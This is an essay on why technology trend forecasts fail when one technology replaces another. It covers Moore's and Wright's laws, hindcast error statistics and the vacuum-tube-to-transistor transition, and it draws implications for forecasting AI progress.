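# How Technology Forecasts Failed When a New Technology Replaced the Old One, and What Follows for Forecasting AI

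## What a trend forecast assumes

Technology forecasting predicts what machines, materials and techniques will be able to do, and how fast people will adopt them. Governments and companies have practiced it systematically since the end of the Second World War. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study for the US defense department, groups the methods into expert judgment, trend analysis, models, and scenarios. In trend analysis, the simplest of these, the forecaster extends a record of past progress into the future.

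Some forecasts fail because a new technology replaces the one whose past record they rely on. In June 1957 Hugo Gernsback, who published the American magazine *Radio-Electronics*, addressed his readers' repeated question about whether the transistor would replace the vacuum tube. The transistor was a solid-state switch and amplifier less than ten years old, and the tube was the glass device that did the same work in most radios and televisions. Gernsback (1957), in *Transistor Growth*, answered that he did not believe it ever would. Tubes were outselling transistors by about 35 to one, and he thought both were "here to stay." By the end of the 1960s semiconductors had taken over most of electronics, and the tube survived in a few special uses.

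### The four parts of a trend forecast

A trend forecast needs a quantity to measure, a curve to fit to it, a time horizon, and an assumption that whatever produced the past trend will keep producing it.

A trend forecaster must first choose a quantity to track, which takes more judgment than it seems to. In *Planning Tools for Informed Decisions* (1995), the forecasting consultants Vanston and Vanston advise starting with the characteristics that matter most to a technology's performance and then finding a number that tracks them. One of their charts, for example, shows the calls handled per employee at a telephone company over a century. They also report many cases in which the data they wanted were missing, unreliable or irrelevant.

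Next the forecaster fits a curve, usually an exponential, which grows by the same percentage every year and so has a constant doubling time. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, which is easy to spot and extend. But Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, stress that success depends on picking a suitable curve. The main alternative is the S-curve, which starts slowly, grows fast, then levels off toward a ceiling. Early on, it looks just like an exponential. In its most common form, the logistic curve, the yearly growth rate equals a starting rate multiplied by (1 − *y*/*L*), where *y* is the present level and *L* the ceiling. The growth rate is therefore 99% of the starting rate at 1% of the ceiling, 90% at 10%, and 50% at the halfway point. Real data scatter by more than a few percent, so for a long time they fit both curves equally well.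 LessWrong's *Technological Forecasting* raises the same problem with extending exponentials.

The horizon is how far ahead the forecaster extends the line. Vanston and Vanston suggest extending a trend for about half as long as it has already held, so five more years for a ten-year record. They base this rule of thumb on their experience and report no test of it. Gordon Moore was even more cautious about Moore's law, his observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the early 1980s he told one of the Vanstons that for years he had felt real trepidation about using it in business decisions, because he knew how hard the past gains had been to achieve.

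Vanston and Vanston presume that a trend will hold as long as the forces behind it, such as demand, budgets and advances in supporting technology, stay roughly intact. The plotted points cannot confirm this assumption. Vanston and Vanston also point out that an extrapolation does not indicate how anyone will achieve the advance. The forecaster therefore cannot tell from the trend when a technology is nearing its limits, but the forecast can also come true through a method nobody had in mind when they drew the line.

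### Candles, gas lamps and the cost of light

Artificial light shows why the choice of quantity matters. Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, which draws on the economic historians Roger Fouquet and Peter Pearson, traces British lighting over seven centuries. A candle gave about 28 lumen-hours of light per kilowatt-hour of energy in 1700 (a lumen is a unit of visible light) and about 80 in 1900. Gas lamps improved from 68 in 1800 to 880 in 1950. Each of these is a device-level trend, the record of one kind of device or method.

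Extending the candle's record from 1900 for another century at the same rate would have given about 135 lumen-hours for 2000. Extending the gas record from 1950 would have given roughly 2,100. The actual British average in 2000 was 25,000, because by then nearly all the light came from electricity. The candle forecast might have been accurate for candles, but it was far too low for lighting as a whole.

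A function-level trend tracks a service, whatever device supplies it. For light, the natural measure is the price of a million lumen-hours, averaged over all the sources in use and weighted by how much light each supplied. By that measure, the cost in Britain fell from around £34,000 in the 1300s to £2.15 in 2023, in 2000 prices. Nordhaus also studied the price of lighting as a service in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, but to find out how well price statistics cope when the goods themselves change.

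The average hides large changes in lighting technology. Candles supplied at least 90% of British lighting in the early 1700s. By 1850 gas supplied 78%, according to Our World in Data's *From candles to electrons*, and by 1950 electricity had almost the whole market. A new technology could replace the old one even when its energy cost more. Electricity was at first five times as expensive as gas, so a forecaster who compared only fuel prices would have picked gas. But electric lamps were ten times as efficient, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*, so their light cost about half as much.

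Gas lighting and electric lighting are different paradigms. A paradigm here is the basic method that a field shares for improving its products. Kurzweil (2001) uses a similar definition in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, where a paradigm is a method or approach to solving a problem, such as shrinking the transistors on a chip to make computers more powerful. A device-level trend usually stays within one paradigm, while a function-level trend can span several.

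In *The Industry-Technology Life Cycle* (1987), the physicist and economist Robert Ayres explained why progress within a paradigm might level off, without assuming that it must follow a particular curve. In his account, researchers take the best ideas first after a breakthrough, and each further gain costs more until the field runs into the next barrier. His best data come from oil refining. The first process for cracking heavy oil into gasoline, in 1913, cost $92,000 to develop. The processes that followed in 1922, 1936 and 1942 cost $7 million, $11 million and $15 million, and each improved performance by 22% to 35%. Performance did not improve after 1942.

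One industry is weak evidence for a general pattern. *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (Sood and Tellis, 2005) examined 14 technologies from four markets and did not find the single S-curve that textbooks predict. Progress looked more like a staircase, with long periods of no improvement followed by sharp jumps. This makes forecasting harder, because a flat period may mean that a technology has reached its limit or may come before another jump.

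### What happens when a technology nears its limit

Suppose, though, that the limit is real. The trend can then go four ways.

A successor may arrive in time to continue the function-level trend at about its old pace. Computing is the standard example. Kurzweil plotted the speed per $1,000 of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century and counted five paradigms: mechanical calculators, relays, tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Calculations per dollar kept rising after the tube lost its market. Koh and Magee, two researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, did a similar study for information, then assembled more than a hundred years of records for technologies that store, transport or transform energy. *Technological Parasitism* (2019), a later survey, summarizes their results as continuous progress in each function, whichever device was dominant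 at the time. This strongly supports forecasting at the level of the function, though information and energy are both fields in which successors kept arriving.

A successor technology may also make the trend steeper. The great fall in the price of light began only in the nineteenth century, so a forecaster in 1800 who tracked the price of light rather than candles would still have been far too cautious. Computing is a partial example. In Kurzweil's data, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966. Over sixteen years, the older pace gives a 40-fold gain and the newer pace gives a 256-fold gain. A 1950 forecast that used the right quantity and the right kind of curve would therefore have been more than six times too low by 1966. AI's move to reasoning models, which began in late 2024, may be another example.

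A trend can also stall because no successor is ready. Fusion power is a clear example. Physicists built a fusion bomb soon after the fission bomb, and according to Ayres, most of them assumed that a controlled fusion reactor would not be much harder to build than a fission one. But no known magnetic container could keep the hot gas stable, and the expected date of a working power plant moved back year by year. Expert systems, the AI programs of the 1980s that applied a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules, also stalled with no successor ready. American oil production peaked in 1970 and fell for decades until a late successor, shale drilling, raised it again.

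In the remaining outcome, a different technology removes the need for what the forecaster was measuring. Around 1940, managers at the Bell telephone system saw that demand for relays, the electromechanical switches in telephone exchanges, was growing so fast that the relays would use huge amounts of electricity by the 1960s. Their search for a low-power switch led to the transistor, which made the forecast irrelevant. Processor clock speed, the number of cycles a chip runs through each second, is a later and better documented case. Chip makers largely stopped raising it in the mid-2000s and put several processors on one chip instead. Forecasts of clock speed failed badly, but computers kept getting more powerful.

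These outcomes are easier to tell apart afterwards than at the time, and some technologies never reach any of them. *Modeling Technological Deployment and Renewal* (2025), a study of how industries age, contrasts lighting, where one device displaced another, with products that reach a plateau and stay there as each worn-out unit is replaced by a better version of the same design. Old technologies can even gain from new ones. Odlyzko points out in *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* that Britain's horse population kept growing until 1905, despite expectations that the railways would replace horses, because horses were needed to haul freight to the stations. So Gernsback's expectation that the tube and the transistor would coexist was not foolish. He compared them to radio and television, which did coexist.

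### The present paradigm in AI

AI has a paradigm in the same sense as lighting or computing. Most leading language models are transformers, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017. A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on adjustable values, billions of them in these models. A transformer uses those values to weigh up the earlier parts of a text when it predicts what comes next. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, the model repeatedly makes such predictions on enormous quantities of text or other data, and the training process adjusts the values to reduce its errors. Developers found that the errors shrink along a fairly smooth curve as they build larger models and use more data and computing power ("compute"), an approach called scaling. Since 2024, much of the gain has come from a later stage that produces reasoning models.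 In that stage, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train a language model to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. The curve that links pretraining compute to prediction error is a device-level trend, while the record of which tasks AI systems can complete, by whatever method, is a function-level one. A forecaster who uses the curve to predict the record assumes that the current method will last.

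### What counts as a documented case

Learning from past forecasts requires cases with a dated forecast, a stated quantity and a known outcome. Gernsback's forecast barely meets these criteria. His editorial is dated, he printed the sales figures for tubes and transistors beside his claim, and the outcome is well known. However, he did not fit a curve, and he gave no time horizon more specific than "ever".

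Forecast dates are easier to get wrong than one might expect. In 1987, Ayres cited a forecast by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, as a classic example of over-optimism. Simon had predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess players within ten years. Ayres placed the forecast in the 1960s, but Simon made it in 1957. Ayres added that nobody was still predicting how long the machines would need. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Simon's date was about thirty years too early, which is a serious error, but he was right that a computer could do it. Only a forecast with a date lets readers distinguish an error about timing from an error about what is possible.

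Popular lists of foolish predictions fail this test. Many of the quotations have no reliable source. The lists often include Thomas Watson of IBM forecasting a world market for five computers, but no one has found a speech or document in which he did so. Ken Olsen, who led the computer maker DEC, did express doubt about computers in the home, and Odlyzko repeats the story, but Olsen later explained that he had meant a central machine that would run the household. Forecasters also get credit for correct predictions they didn't make. The website RF Cafe reprints Gernsback's editorial in full, but its introduction credits him with foreseeing that transistors would totally replace tubes, the reverse of what he wrote in the editorial.

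Selection is a worse problem for lists of failed forecasts than poor sourcing, because the compiler picks every item for being wrong. In the same month as Gernsback's editorial, a journal for film and television engineers published *The Role of Transistors in Electronics* (1957), whose abstract forecast that transistors "should soon" become the main active element in circuits. Because that forecast was right, the lists leave it out. Consultants are tempted to pick successes instead. Vanston and Vanston tell of an energy company whose forecasters used trends in fuel efficiency to project a stable oil price of $15 to $20 a barrel when many experts expected $50 to $200. They report that the projection was quite accurate. The story may well be true, but a collection of failures or successes can't show how often trend forecasts fail. To measure that, somebody has to gather the forecasts first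 and check the outcomes afterwards.

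## How trend forecasts are calculated and how wrong they usually are

A trend forecast is easy to test on past data because it requires no judgment once the forecaster has picked a formula. In a test called a hindcast, researchers hide the part of an old record after some year, forecast it from the earlier part and measure the error. A group around the complexity scientist J. Doyne Farmer, first at the Santa Fe Institute and later at Oxford, has run tens of thousands of hindcasts on dozens of technologies. The results show how large the error usually is, which a forecaster needs to know before blaming a particular miss on a new paradigm.

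### Moore's law and Wright's law

Farmer's group mostly tracks the cost of one unit of a product, such as a transistor or a watt of solar capacity, after inflation. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested a generalized Moore's law, in which the cost of any technology falls by the same percentage every year:

cost = *B* × e^(−*at*)

Here *B* sets the starting level, *t* is the time in years and *a* is the rate of decline. With *a* = 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

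Theodore Wright, an aeronautical engineer, had proposed something different in 1936 after studying the cost of airplanes. In Wright's law the calendar doesn't matter. Cost depends on cumulative production *x*, meaning every unit that anyone has made so far:

cost = *B* × *x*^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative production, *x*, multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*), whether from one thousand units to two thousand or from one million to two million. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated *w* at 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling cut the price by about 23%, and at 0.85 for transistors, a cut of about 44% per doubling.

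The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by making things. If that is right, a government can make solar power cheap sooner by buying panels. Under Moore's law, buying panels would not speed up the fall in cost, which depends only on time.

In most historical records, Wright's law and Moore's law are almost impossible to tell apart. Devendra Sahal showed why in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially at a rate *g*, Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with *w* = *a*/*g*, where *w* is the exponent in Wright's law and *a* is the rate at which the price falls. For solar modules, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.318 a year (about 37%) while the price fell at a rate of 0.121 (about 11%). Dividing 0.121 by 0.318 gives 0.38, the same exponent that Lafond and colleagues got by comparing price with production directly. Nagy and colleagues made the same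 comparison for 62 technologies and found a close match for nearly all of them.

Moore's law and Wright's law give different forecasts only when the growth rate of production changes. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026) calculate in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* that wind and solar power would supply all the world's useful energy by around 2036 at present growth rates, so their growth has to slow fairly soon. The paper forecasts that solar electricity will cost about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050 under Moore's law, and $12 to $15 under Wright's law with plausible slower growth.

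### Putting an error bar on the line

You can't judge from a trend line alone whether a forecast error is large. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) calculated how large an error to expect. They measured errors in the natural logarithm of cost, so an error of 0.69 always means the forecast was off by a factor of two, whether the product is cheap or expensive.

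They assume that log cost, *y*, moves like this:

*y*(this year) = *y*(last year) + *μ* + *n*

The drift *μ* is the average yearly change, which is negative for an improving technology. The shock *n* is drawn each year from a normal distribution with standard deviation *K*. Statisticians call this a random walk with drift.

In a random walk, the effects of price shocks persist. Suppose a silicon shortage raises the price of solar modules by 10%. A forecaster who fits an ordinary line through the data treats the increase as temporary, so the forecast returns to the line the following year. Nagy and colleagues used fitted lines, so their solar forecast begins with a sudden drop. In the random walk, every later price is 10% higher than it would otherwise have been, unless new shocks offset the old one. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecasts better on average, especially over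 short horizons.

The forecaster averages the last *m* yearly changes in price to estimate the drift, then extends the latest price at that rate for *τ* years. The prices in between cancel out in the average, so the estimated drift depends only on the oldest and newest prices in the record.

This forecast can go wrong in two ways. Future shocks will push the price around, and since there are *τ* of them, each with variance *K*², they contribute *K*²*τ*. The estimated slope is also slightly off, because past shocks contaminated it. An average of *m* changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*, and extending it for *τ* years multiplies the slope's error by *τ* and its variance by *τ*². Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add up:

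error variance = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

When a forecast extends as far ahead as the record goes back, error in the estimated slope accounts for half the variance of the forecast error, and at longer horizons it accounts for more than half. Vanston and Vanston's rule of thumb, to extend a trend for half as long as it has held, seems sensible because the slope then accounts for only a third of the variance.

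Suppose a technology has *K* = 0.15, the figure for solar modules, and we use 15 years of data (*m* = 15) to forecast 10 years ahead (*τ* = 10). Then *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 + 100/15, or 16.7. Multiplying by *K*², or 0.0225, gives 0.375, and the square root of that, 0.61, is the standard error. In ordinary prices this is a factor of about 1.8 either way. If the product costs $1 today and its log cost has fallen by 0.10 a year, the middle forecast is 37 cents, and the true price should be between 20 and 68 cents about two times in three.

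That range is too narrow for two reasons, both of which Farmer and Lafond include in their full formula. The first is that the forecaster doesn't know *K* and must estimate it from the same few years of data, which multiplies the expected squared error by (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3). For a 15-year record, this raises the standard error only from 0.61 to 0.66, but for a five-year record it doubles the expected squared error.

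Shocks also tend to run in streaks. Farmer and Lafond let a fraction *θ* of each year's shock carry over into the next year, and the bracket *τ* + *τ*²/*m* then becomes

[−2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)] / (1 + *θ*²)

With *θ* = 0, this reduces to the simple formula. With *θ* = 0.63, the value that best matched their data, the standard error in the example rises from 0.61 to 0.82, which corresponds to a factor of 2.3 above or below the forecast. For long records and long horizons, Lafond and colleagues approximate this by multiplying the simple variance by (1 + *θ*)²/(1 + *θ*²), which is about 1.9 here.

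### What the hindcasts found

Nagy and colleagues ran the first large comparison of such laws. They collected cost and production records for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, hardware and energy, each covering 10 to 39 years without a gap. For every possible starting year, they fitted six formulas to the earlier data and forecast all the later years. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind and slightly worse at long horizons. A formula of Nordhaus's that combined the two laws fitted the past data well, but they dropped it because its forecasts were so erratic. They analyzed the 37,745 forecast errors from the other five formulas.

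Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error starts at about 0.17 and rises by about 0.025 for each year of the forecast horizon. Forecasts were therefore typically off by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years and about 3 after twenty. The errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws.

Wright's law also had an advantage in hindcasts. It forecasts cost from cumulative production, and a hindcast supplies the true later production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, it only slightly outperformed Moore's law when Lafond and colleagues reran the comparison on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. They explained that Wright's law would do better if large yearly swings in production growth carried through to cumulative production, but adding up all the past years smooths out those swings.

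Farmer and Lafond tested the error bars with hindcasts. They used only six years of data for each forecast, which let them make 6,391 forecasts for up to 20 years ahead. They divided each error by the technology's own noise so that they could pool technologies as different as polystyrene and memory chips. The simple formula correctly predicted how the errors grew, but the real squared errors were about twice as large as it predicted. Setting *θ* to 0.63 corrected this at nearly every horizon, and the pooled errors then followed the predicted distribution.

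This success counts for less because Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 to make the errors match. The streakiness they measured in the individual technologies averaged only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value. So 0.63 may also reflect other problems, such as slopes that really did change.

Two other results are relevant to paradigm changes. Forecasts more than about eleven years ahead tended to predict slightly faster progress than actually occurred. Forecasts also improved when they used more years of past data, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond could test properly. This suggests that slopes did not change often, because frequent changes would have made older data misleading.

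A forecast error that is ordinary for one technology can be very surprising for another. The table applies the correlated formula to four technologies, using the yearly decline and noise that Farmer and Lafond measured for each. It assumes 15 years of past data and a forecast 10 years ahead.

| Technology | Yearly fall in log cost | Noise *K* | Forecast fall in cost over 10 years | One standard error | Two standard errors |
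|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind turbines (Denmark) | 0.04 | 0.05 | 1.5-fold | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.7 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.7-fold | factor of 2.3 | factor of 5 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 0.24 | about 150-fold | factor of 3.7 | factor of 14 |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 0.45 | 0.38 | about 90-fold | factor of 8 | factor of 63 |

Technologies that improve faster generally have noisier trends, so a tenfold forecast error would be unremarkable for memory chips but extraordinary for wind turbines. This noise makes a change of paradigm hardest to detect in the technologies that are improving fastest. Most AI trend lines are also based on short records, which further widens the range of forecast errors to expect.

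### Whether the records already contain changes of device

Farmer and Lafond point out that several of their records contain clear breaks in the trend. They didn't model the breaks, but their error figures include the resulting misses, and they conclude that breaks are not "so large and so common" as to make forecasting hopeless. DNA sequencing is probably the best example. Its cost record runs from 2001 to 2013, and in 2008 the large sequencing centers replaced the older Sanger method with newer machines that read many fragments at once. It has by far the highest noise in the set, with *K* = 0.83.

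But *K* goes up only after the break. A forecaster in 2007 would have estimated the noise from the calmer years before the switch, so the error bar would have been much too narrow for the years after it.

Most of the records also track a single product. Nagy and colleagues included a record only if its unit kept the same function throughout. The transistor series counts only transistors, although those on a modern chip differ greatly from the separate components of earlier decades, and it leaves out the vacuum tubes that came before them. The hindcasts therefore include improvements, sometimes drastic ones, in how companies make a product, but few cases in which a different product replaces it.

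Farmer and Lafond's data mostly leave out technologies that failed. They started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, including crude oil, gasoline and nuclear electricity. This was reasonable because they were interested in improving technologies, but they used the whole record to decide which to drop, including the years they then forecast. A forecaster at the time could not have known which technologies to leave out. The original 66 came from whatever cost curves the researchers could find in the literature, a large share of them for chemicals from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. This also favors successful technologies, because hardly anyone publishes a cost curve for a product that its makers abandoned after a few years.

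The records are also short, often 15 or 20 years, so only a few technologies have enough data to test a 20-year forecast. For these reasons, the published errors are a lower limit on the errors of a real forecaster, who doesn't know whether the technology will survive.

### Forecasts made since

*Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of the group's work on these models. After tests on about 60 technologies, Baumgärtner and Farmer still rank Moore's and Wright's laws as the two best statistical methods and consider the choice between them an open question. They also report that outcomes for renewable energy have typically fallen within the 95% ranges of the group's forecasts.

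One of those forecasts is now old enough to check. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond started from a solar module price of $0.82 per watt in 2013 and a fall of about 9.5% a year, which puts the middle forecast for 2023 at about $0.30. Baumgärtner and Farmer put the 2023 cost at $0.26, in 2020 dollars. Farmer and Lafond also gave a chance of about 5% that the price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013.

Farmer and Lafond's forecast for the growth of solar energy itself has done worse. They warned that production strays from an exponential trend more than cost does, but they extended the trend anyway and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is about a fifth of final energy use. The International Energy Agency's optimistic scenario at the time, in which solar panels generate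 16% of electricity in 2050, will probably prove too slow.

A cost trend can also flatten without any new technology. Baumgärtner and Farmer split the cost of wind power into the turbine, which has become about 4% cheaper a year since 1980, and everything else in the project, such as installation and permits, which has not become cheaper in nearly three decades. As turbines get cheaper, these other costs make up more of the total. They therefore expect the cost of wind power to level off at about $35 per megawatt-hour, while a simple learning curve predicts that it will fall indefinitely. Baumgärtner and Farmer expect no such floor for solar, where both parts of the cost have fallen about 12% a year.

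The evidence that a richer model would fix these problems is poor. Baumgärtner and Farmer blame overfitting, in which a model with too many adjustable parts mistakes noise for pattern, for many failed forecasts of renewable costs. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) gives a recent example. Each of its models made 2,393 predictions for 2005 to 2023, estimating the chance that the best performance on a given capability would advance in a given year. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market to four measures of the capability's own history made the predictions worse in most years and made the more confident ones too confident. The standard way of fitting S-curves also gives biased estimates, as Wagenvoort (2026) shows in *A brief exploration of S-curves*.

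### How often experts are right

Most published technology forecasts come from expert judgment rather than a formula. They rarely include error bars, so studies of their accuracy report the share that proved correct.

In *The Year 2000*, published in 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely before the end of the century. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) is the best-known check of past forecasts. It reports that a panel of eight reviewers judged fewer than half of the forecasts on the list good and timely. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder that has also reviewed old forecasts, considered Albright's method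 reasonable.

The economist John Kay reads the same list as a warning about trends. Someone in 1966 who extended recent trends in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more progress than happened, including undersea colonies and artificial moons to light cities. They would have expected too little only in electronics. Automated grocery stores were technically possible, but they failed because shoppers didn't want them.

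Albright's result isn't unique to the 1960s. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise improved accuracy slightly at best, and expertise in the specific field didn't improve it. Predictions about a technology's effects on society were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology.

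Some forecasters have higher scores, but these aren't comparable because a hit rate depends on how bold the forecasts were. The futurist Andy Hines reports about 67% for himself and his colleagues, and says Kurzweil claims 78% for himself. The blogger Dan Luu, who scored a number of well-known futurists, gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, for very conservative predictions that mostly bet against other people's bad ones. Luu was harshest on Alvin Toffler, the author of *Future Shock*, who often declared a trend important and likely to last just as it was about to stop.

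Experts' errors about cost are easier to compare with a trend line, and some are large and consistently in one direction. For several decades, American forecasts of the cost of nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three, according to Farmer and Lafond. For solar power, the large economic models behind climate policy overestimated future costs for years, while simple trend lines did well.

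Wise also found no significant difference in accuracy between predictions that things would stay the same and predictions of change, which suggests that predicting an old device would last was no more reliable than predicting its replacement.

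## Vacuum tubes and transistors

The switch from vacuum tubes to transistors is well documented, with published forecasts from 1952 to 1968 and yearly sales figures for both devices over much of that period. Several forecasters judged the transistor by its current faults, which were shrinking fast, and the tube by its current sales, a large part of which were replacements for sets that people already owned.

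### Why a tube needs heat

A vacuum tube controls a current that flows through a vacuum. A heater makes a metal cathode so hot that electrons escape from it, and a positively charged metal anode attracts them. In a triode, the basic amplifying tube, a metal grid sits between the two. A small negative charge on the grid holds the electrons back, so a small change in grid voltage produces a large change in current. The tube can therefore amplify a signal or act as a switch (lcamtuf, 2022).

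A transistor does the same job inside a solid crystal, usually germanium in the 1950s. In *The Future of the Transistor*, Lee de Forest (1952), the triode's inventor, compared the free electrons in a tube with the transistor's loosely bound ones, which could still "hop, skip, and slide about" in the solid. A transistor needs no heater because its electrons never have to escape from the material.

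Engineers could shrink a vacuum tube's glass and metal, but they still had to heat its cathode, which emits hardly any electrons when cold. Even the smallest tubes needed about 600 milliwatts for this, according to lcamtuf, whether or not they were doing anything useful. Time's *Transistor Transition* (1958) reports that a single computer of the time could contain up to 25,000 tubes. At 600 milliwatts each, their heaters alone would draw 15 kilowatts.

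In April 1959, the electronics company RCA presented the Nuvistor, a thimble-sized vacuum tube, as a major breakthrough in size, performance and power drain (RCA, 1959). Vacuum tubes were still improving more than a decade after the invention of the transistor. lcamtuf judges that the Nuvistor was competitive with transistors on size, and that tubes lost because transistors were cheaper to make and wasted less power.

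### Forecasts from 1952 to 1968

De Forest wrote his forecast in July 1952 at Gernsback's request. The telephone company's factories were then making a thousand transistors a day, all for the US government, at more than $10 each. When de Forest suggested using transistors in a planned transatlantic cable, the head of the cable company told him that nobody knew how long they would last. By contrast, the tubes in the existing cable to Havana had a rated life of 22 years.

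De Forest still expected transistors to replace tubes soon in hearing aids, guided missiles and artillery fuses. He was most confident about calculating machines. One IBM machine in New York held 6,000 tubes on racks covering about 150 square feet, and he estimated that transistors would need a fiftieth of that area. He thought it was too early to say how widely transistors would be used in radio and television, and he expected tubes to remain indispensable for some purposes, especially at high voltages. Nearly all of this came true, though he gave no dates. He was more open to the transistor than Gernsback was five years later, even though he had more reason to defend the tube.

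Gernsback had three main reasons for his doubts in June 1957, all of them accurate. Factories made few transistors compared with tubes, transistors cost more, and those that worked at high frequencies had only just left the laboratory. But he also reported that transistors' maximum frequency was rising at least several-fold every year and that some types might one day sell for ten cents. He cited an industry forecast that sales would grow from 13 million in 1956 to 125 million in 1959. His conclusion left out this evidence that all three problems were shrinking.

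Prices did fall quickly. Langlois and Steinmueller report in *The Evolution of Competitive Advantage in the Worldwide Semiconductor Industry, 1947-1996* that the average American germanium transistor cost $1.85 in 1957 and 50 cents in 1965. Silicon transistors, which worked over a wider range of temperatures, fell from $17.81 to 86 cents.

Gernsback also argued that transistors were of no use in television sets, since the picture tube was so big that saving space elsewhere was pointless. He thought they would become necessary once flat televisions hung on the wall, and probably not before. He was right that television would be slow to change, but manufacturers switched decades before flat screens became common. Transistors ran cooler than tubes and usually failed less often, which helped even in a large cabinet.

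Optimists also made errors. In 1958 *Time* reported that electronics experts expected sales of semiconductors, including transistors and simpler parts such as diodes, to reach $350 million in 1960 and more than $1 billion in 1967. Sales passed $400 million in 1959, so the first forecast was too low. The second was about right, as American producers shipped $959 million worth in 1968, according to the United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Mounts* (1974).

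In its January 1 market forecast, the trade magazine Electronics (1960) put 1959 tube sales at $825 million, up 13%, including picture tubes and special tubes for the military. It put transistor sales at $250 million, up 121%, and "conservatively" forecast a further 50% rise in 1960. According to figures in Langlois and Steinmueller, unit sales did rise by 55%, but revenue rose by only 36% because prices were falling.

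It was less accurate about tubes. It called the trend toward transistors "a cloud" over the sale of replacement parts and said the trend might "eventually" reduce what consumers spent on them. Sales of replacement tubes had already peaked in 1957. They fell by another 21% between 1959 and 1962, according to figures in The Radio Annual (1964).

Tube makers also appealed directly to engineers through the Electron Tube Information Council, which issued a 66-page comparison of tubes and transistors for circuit designers. A hobbyist shared it decades later in an online thread titled *Transistors (they're crap!) vs Tubes*. The guide was meant more to influence which parts engineers chose than to predict which technology would win.

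Other forecasters had predicted the end of the vacuum tube too early. In April 1963, Electronics World's *$15.1-Billion Electronics Market in 1963* noted that they had done so many times, although tubes remained a major part of the components business. The same article contains one of the most accurate forecasts in the record. L. Berkeley Davis of General Electric expected Americans to buy between 280 and 310 million transistors that year, and they bought 300 million. He was forecasting less than a year ahead, which made the task much easier.

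The last of these forecasts appeared in *Radio-Electronics* in June 1968, when Lachenbruch (1968) wrote in *Looking Ahead* that the tube's funeral "isn't in sight." An industry marketing expert had told him that 83% of that year's color televisions would use tubes throughout and only 3% would use none. Lachenbruch's reasons were sensible, since tube sets were cheaper and needed fewer parts, tubes were improving, and engineers and repairers were used to them.

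He was right that manufacturers would not switch all at once, but he also wrote, incorrectly, that tube sales were close to their all-time high. Sales had peaked at 480 million in 1955. The United States Tariff Commission's *Electronic Receiving Tubes and Transistors* (1971) gives 361 million for 1966 and 254 million for 1968, just over half the peak.

### A substitution model and Gernsback's figures

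A forecaster can learn more from the ratio of the two devices' sales than from either figure alone. Fisher and Pry (1971), in *A simple substitution model of technological change*, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that once a new technology has won a few percent of a market, it goes on to take the rest. Its share of combined sales follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, which becomes a straight line when written in terms of the ratio:

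ln(new units / old units) = *b* × (*t* − *t*₀)

Here *b* is the amount by which the logarithm of the ratio rises each year, and *t*₀ is the date when the two technologies sell equally, so that the logarithm is 0. The ratio grows by the same factor every year, so a new device takes as long to go from 1% to 2% of the old one's sales as from 50% to 100%. Anyone who watches only the old device's sales will barely notice the first doubling.

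Fisher and Pry reported that the formula fitted a wide variety of past substitutions remarkably well. In *A Generalized Model for Market Substitution*, Spinrad agreed that such substitutions are well established but thought the theory behind the logistic form was not.

Gernsback did not have the formula, but he had printed all the numbers needed to apply it. In 1956 Americans bought 13 million transistors and 464 million tubes, a ratio of 0.028, whose natural logarithm is −3.57. The industry forecast 125 million transistors for 1959. If tube sales stayed at 464 million, the ratio would be 0.269 and its logarithm −1.31. The logarithm would rise by 2.26 in three years, or 0.75 a year, so the ratio would slightly more than double each year.

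At that pace, going from −1.31 in the middle of 1959 to zero would take another 1.7 years, so transistors would overtake tubes early in 1961, less than four years after the editorial. The line also closely fits the industry's forecasts for the years between. It gives 28 million transistors for 1957 and 59 million for 1958, and the industry expected 26 million and 59 million. Gernsback did not believe "for a moment" that the transistor would ever supplant the tube, but the forecast he printed implied that transistors would be ahead within a few years.

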